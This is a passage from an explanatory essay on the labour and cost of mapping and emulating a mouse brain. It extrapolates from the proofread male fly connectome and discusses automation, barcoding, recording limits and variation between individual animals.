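The male fly map gives a good idea of how much work proofreading takes. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, estimate that they spent 44 person-years proofreading 166,691 neurons. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from one of the institutes involved, gives the same figure for the published version. At 2,000 working hours a year, the average is

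$$\frac{44 \times 2{,}000 \text{ hours}}{166{,}691 \text{ neurons}} \approx 0.53 \text{ hours, or 32 minutes per neuron}$$

At the same rate, a mouse brain would need

$$44 \times \frac{70{,}000{,}000}{166{,}691} \approx 18{,}500 \text{ person-years}$$

Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. If they all worked only on proofreading, it would take them 37 years.

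The "fully proofread" fly map was also incomplete. Berg and colleagues traced essentially every neuron, but only 40% of the detected connections have both ends attached to a proofread neuron. A mouse map of the same quality would leave out more than half of the connections.

Mouse neurons may take much longer than half an hour each, because many are far larger. A mouse brain has about 420 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system but about 8,000 times its volume, so the mouse has about 19 times as much tissue per neuron. If the work were proportional to volume instead of the number of neurons, the total would be around 360,000 person-years.

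Long axons are especially difficult to trace, because a single mistake can cut off everything beyond it. If software has a 99% chance of following an axon correctly through each tenth of a millimetre, it has a 90% chance of tracing a 1-millimetre axon without error, but only a 37% chance for a 10-millimetre axon. People proofreading a fly brain can spot a missing branch by comparing a neuron with its counterpart in another fly, but most neurons in a mouse's cortex have no exact counterpart in another mouse.

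However, the 70 million figure makes the job look harder than it is in one respect. About 52 million of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are tiny cells with a few short dendrites. Proofreading only the 8.6 million neurons in the neocortex would take about 2,300 person-years at the rate achieved for the fly, although they are some of the larger and more difficult cells.

### What automation would save

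Estimates of the cost of a mouse connectome differ by a factor of 200, mostly because of the cost of proofreading. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which put imaging at $200–300 million and proofreading at another $7–21 billion. Schons, who also worked on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, now thinks a mouse connectome could cost about $100 million and take about five years.

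Dividing by 70 million neurons makes it easier to compare these figures with earlier projects.

| Cost per neuron | Source of the figure | Cost for 70 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | Original worm connectome | $1.2 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of fish larvae | $7 billion |
| $1.40 | Schons's estimate for the mouse | $100 million |

The cost per neuron has therefore fallen by a factor of about 165, and reaching Schons's figure would require a further 70-fold fall. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. But the past fall partly reflects the choice of animals, since fish larvae have small neurons, so the trend may not continue in mice.

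Better software would change the labour estimates dramatically:

| Human work that remains | Person-years, by number of neurons | Person-years, by volume |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 18,500 | 360,000 |
| One-tenth | 1,850 | 36,000 |
| One-hundredth | 185 | 3,600 |

A hundred people could do 185 person-years of work in less than two years. Even 3,600 person-years would be feasible for a large international project. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. They say this makes proofreading cost about as much as imaging, at least for volumes of around a cubic millimetre. If the same were true for a whole brain, proofreading would cost a few hundred million dollars rather than billions.

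Cutting errors tenfold may reduce the work by less than that, though, because people still have to look for the errors that remain. Suppose that 5 of the 32 minutes are spent looking for errors and 27 fixing them. With a tenth as many errors, fixing takes 2.7 minutes but looking still takes 5, so the total falls to 7.7 minutes, about a quarter of the original. To save much more, software has to flag where it is likely to be wrong, so that people can skip the rest.

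One promising approach is to label neurons so that software can use the labels to check its tracing. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own combination of up to 18 proteins, which works as a barcode. If a trace breaks, the software looks for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side of the gap. E11 Bio (2024) expects the method to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. In a later test, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour. The test covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 1/44,000 of a mouse brain, so the hundredfold saving is still a forecast by the method's developer.

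### What a mouse map would leave out

A finished map would still lack the gains, thresholds and chemical signals that determine how the worm's wiring behaves. For a small animal, researchers can try to infer these by recording most of the neurons at once. The most complete recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in fish larvae and half of the nervous system in worms, and they are usually too slow to detect single spikes.

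Zanichelli and colleagues compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of measurements per second, which they cap at 200. The largest recording from a mouse covers about a million neurons twice a second, for a total of 2 million measurements per second. Recording the whole brain at that cap would produce 14 billion, or 7,000 times as many. Researchers have used a faster method, which measures voltage directly, to record just over 300 spiking neurons in mouse cortex for 20 minutes.

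These recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008, but continuing the trend would not be enough. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to record every neuron in a mouse, so they propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals and then applying the results to a mouse's connectome. Success would depend on how well findings from worms, fish and flies apply to mice.

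*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on timelines, treats scanning a brain and working out how it functions as two largely independent problems. That is true of electron microscopy, which reveals little about molecules, but newer methods could make the two overlap. In expansion microscopy, researchers infuse the tissue with a gel that swells, so an ordinary light microscope can show much finer detail. They can also stain particular proteins, and one group located more than 20 in the same piece of mouse brain. A map of each synapse's receptors would leave fewer values to guess, though researchers would still have to measure what the receptors do to a living neuron.

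### Why a fly may be a poor guide to a mouse

A fly's wiring is largely stereotyped, meaning the same types of neuron appear in the same places and make similar connections in every fly. Berg and colleagues sorted the male's neurons into 11,691 types, with an average of 14 cells each, and matched 97.5% of the neurons to cell types in earlier maps of other flies. If a researcher measures how one type responds to its inputs, the result is likely to apply to the same type in other flies. Shiu and colleagues relied on this when they tested a simulation built from one fly's map against experiments on many others.

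Brains differ even between flies. One mapped fly had almost twice as many neurons in its mushroom body as another, according to Scientific American. The neurobiologist Davi Bock suspects that the fly with fewer neurons went hungry while it was growing.

In mammals, experience shapes much more of the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed in the 1960s that if a kitten spends its first months with one eye closed, most of the cells in its visual cortex end up responding only to the other eye. Mouse neurons also come in recognisable types, so measurements of their electrical properties may well carry over from one mouse to another. But a cell's type doesn't determine which of its neighbours it connects to, or how strongly. Those details depend partly on what the animal has learned, which may be why Chen and colleagues' model, built with average mouse wiring, did nothing useful until they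 trained it.

This difference matters less to someone who plans to copy one particular mouse, because the learned connections would be in that mouse's map. But the copy would depend much more on getting each connection's strength right. A modeller who got a fly's circuit slightly wrong could check it against decades of work on the same circuit in other flies, but nobody could do that for connections that exist in only one mouse.

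Neuroscientists who welcomed the first complete map of an adult fly's brain recognised that bigger brains may not follow all the same rules, according to The New York Times' *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail* (2024).

### Why the mouse might be easier than it looks

Optimists can reply that large networks don't need accurate parts. Artificial neural networks usually keep working after engineers delete many of their connections or round off their numbers, and brains evolved to work with noisy cells. Individual errors could also average out across a mouse's many similar cells, which is less likely in a worm. This view has some support from Spaun, which scored the same with simple and detailed neurons, and from the fly model, which tolerated changes in synapse strength.

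But averaging doesn't help when an error affects a whole class of cells in the same way. A tenth of a milligram of LSD can transform a person's perception for hours while leaving the wiring almost untouched, because it acts on the same receptors throughout the brain. A model with the wrong settings for those receptors could be just as far from normal, however many neurons it had. An error like this would also show up in a small piece of tissue, so modellers might catch most of the serious ones by testing each type of cell in a dish, without recording from a whole brain, though nobody knows how many tests would be enough.

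AI could also speed up the work. It already does most of the tracing, and it may help fill in the values that maps leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 model by Wang and colleagues, who trained an artificial network on recordings from the visual cortex of eight mice watching films. To predict brain activity in a new mouse, they kept the core of the network fixed and retrained only its input and output stages. This was more accurate than training a separate network for each mouse, which suggests that mouse brains are similar enough for parts of a model trained on some mice to be reused for others.

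That is good news for anyone trying to fit a mouse simulation with limited data. It is less encouraging for copying wiring, because the network predicted the activity of mouse neurons without information about how they connect. The network also needed many hours of recordings from living animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Better AI can get more out of each recording and help researchers choose their next experiment, but researchers still have to collect the data.
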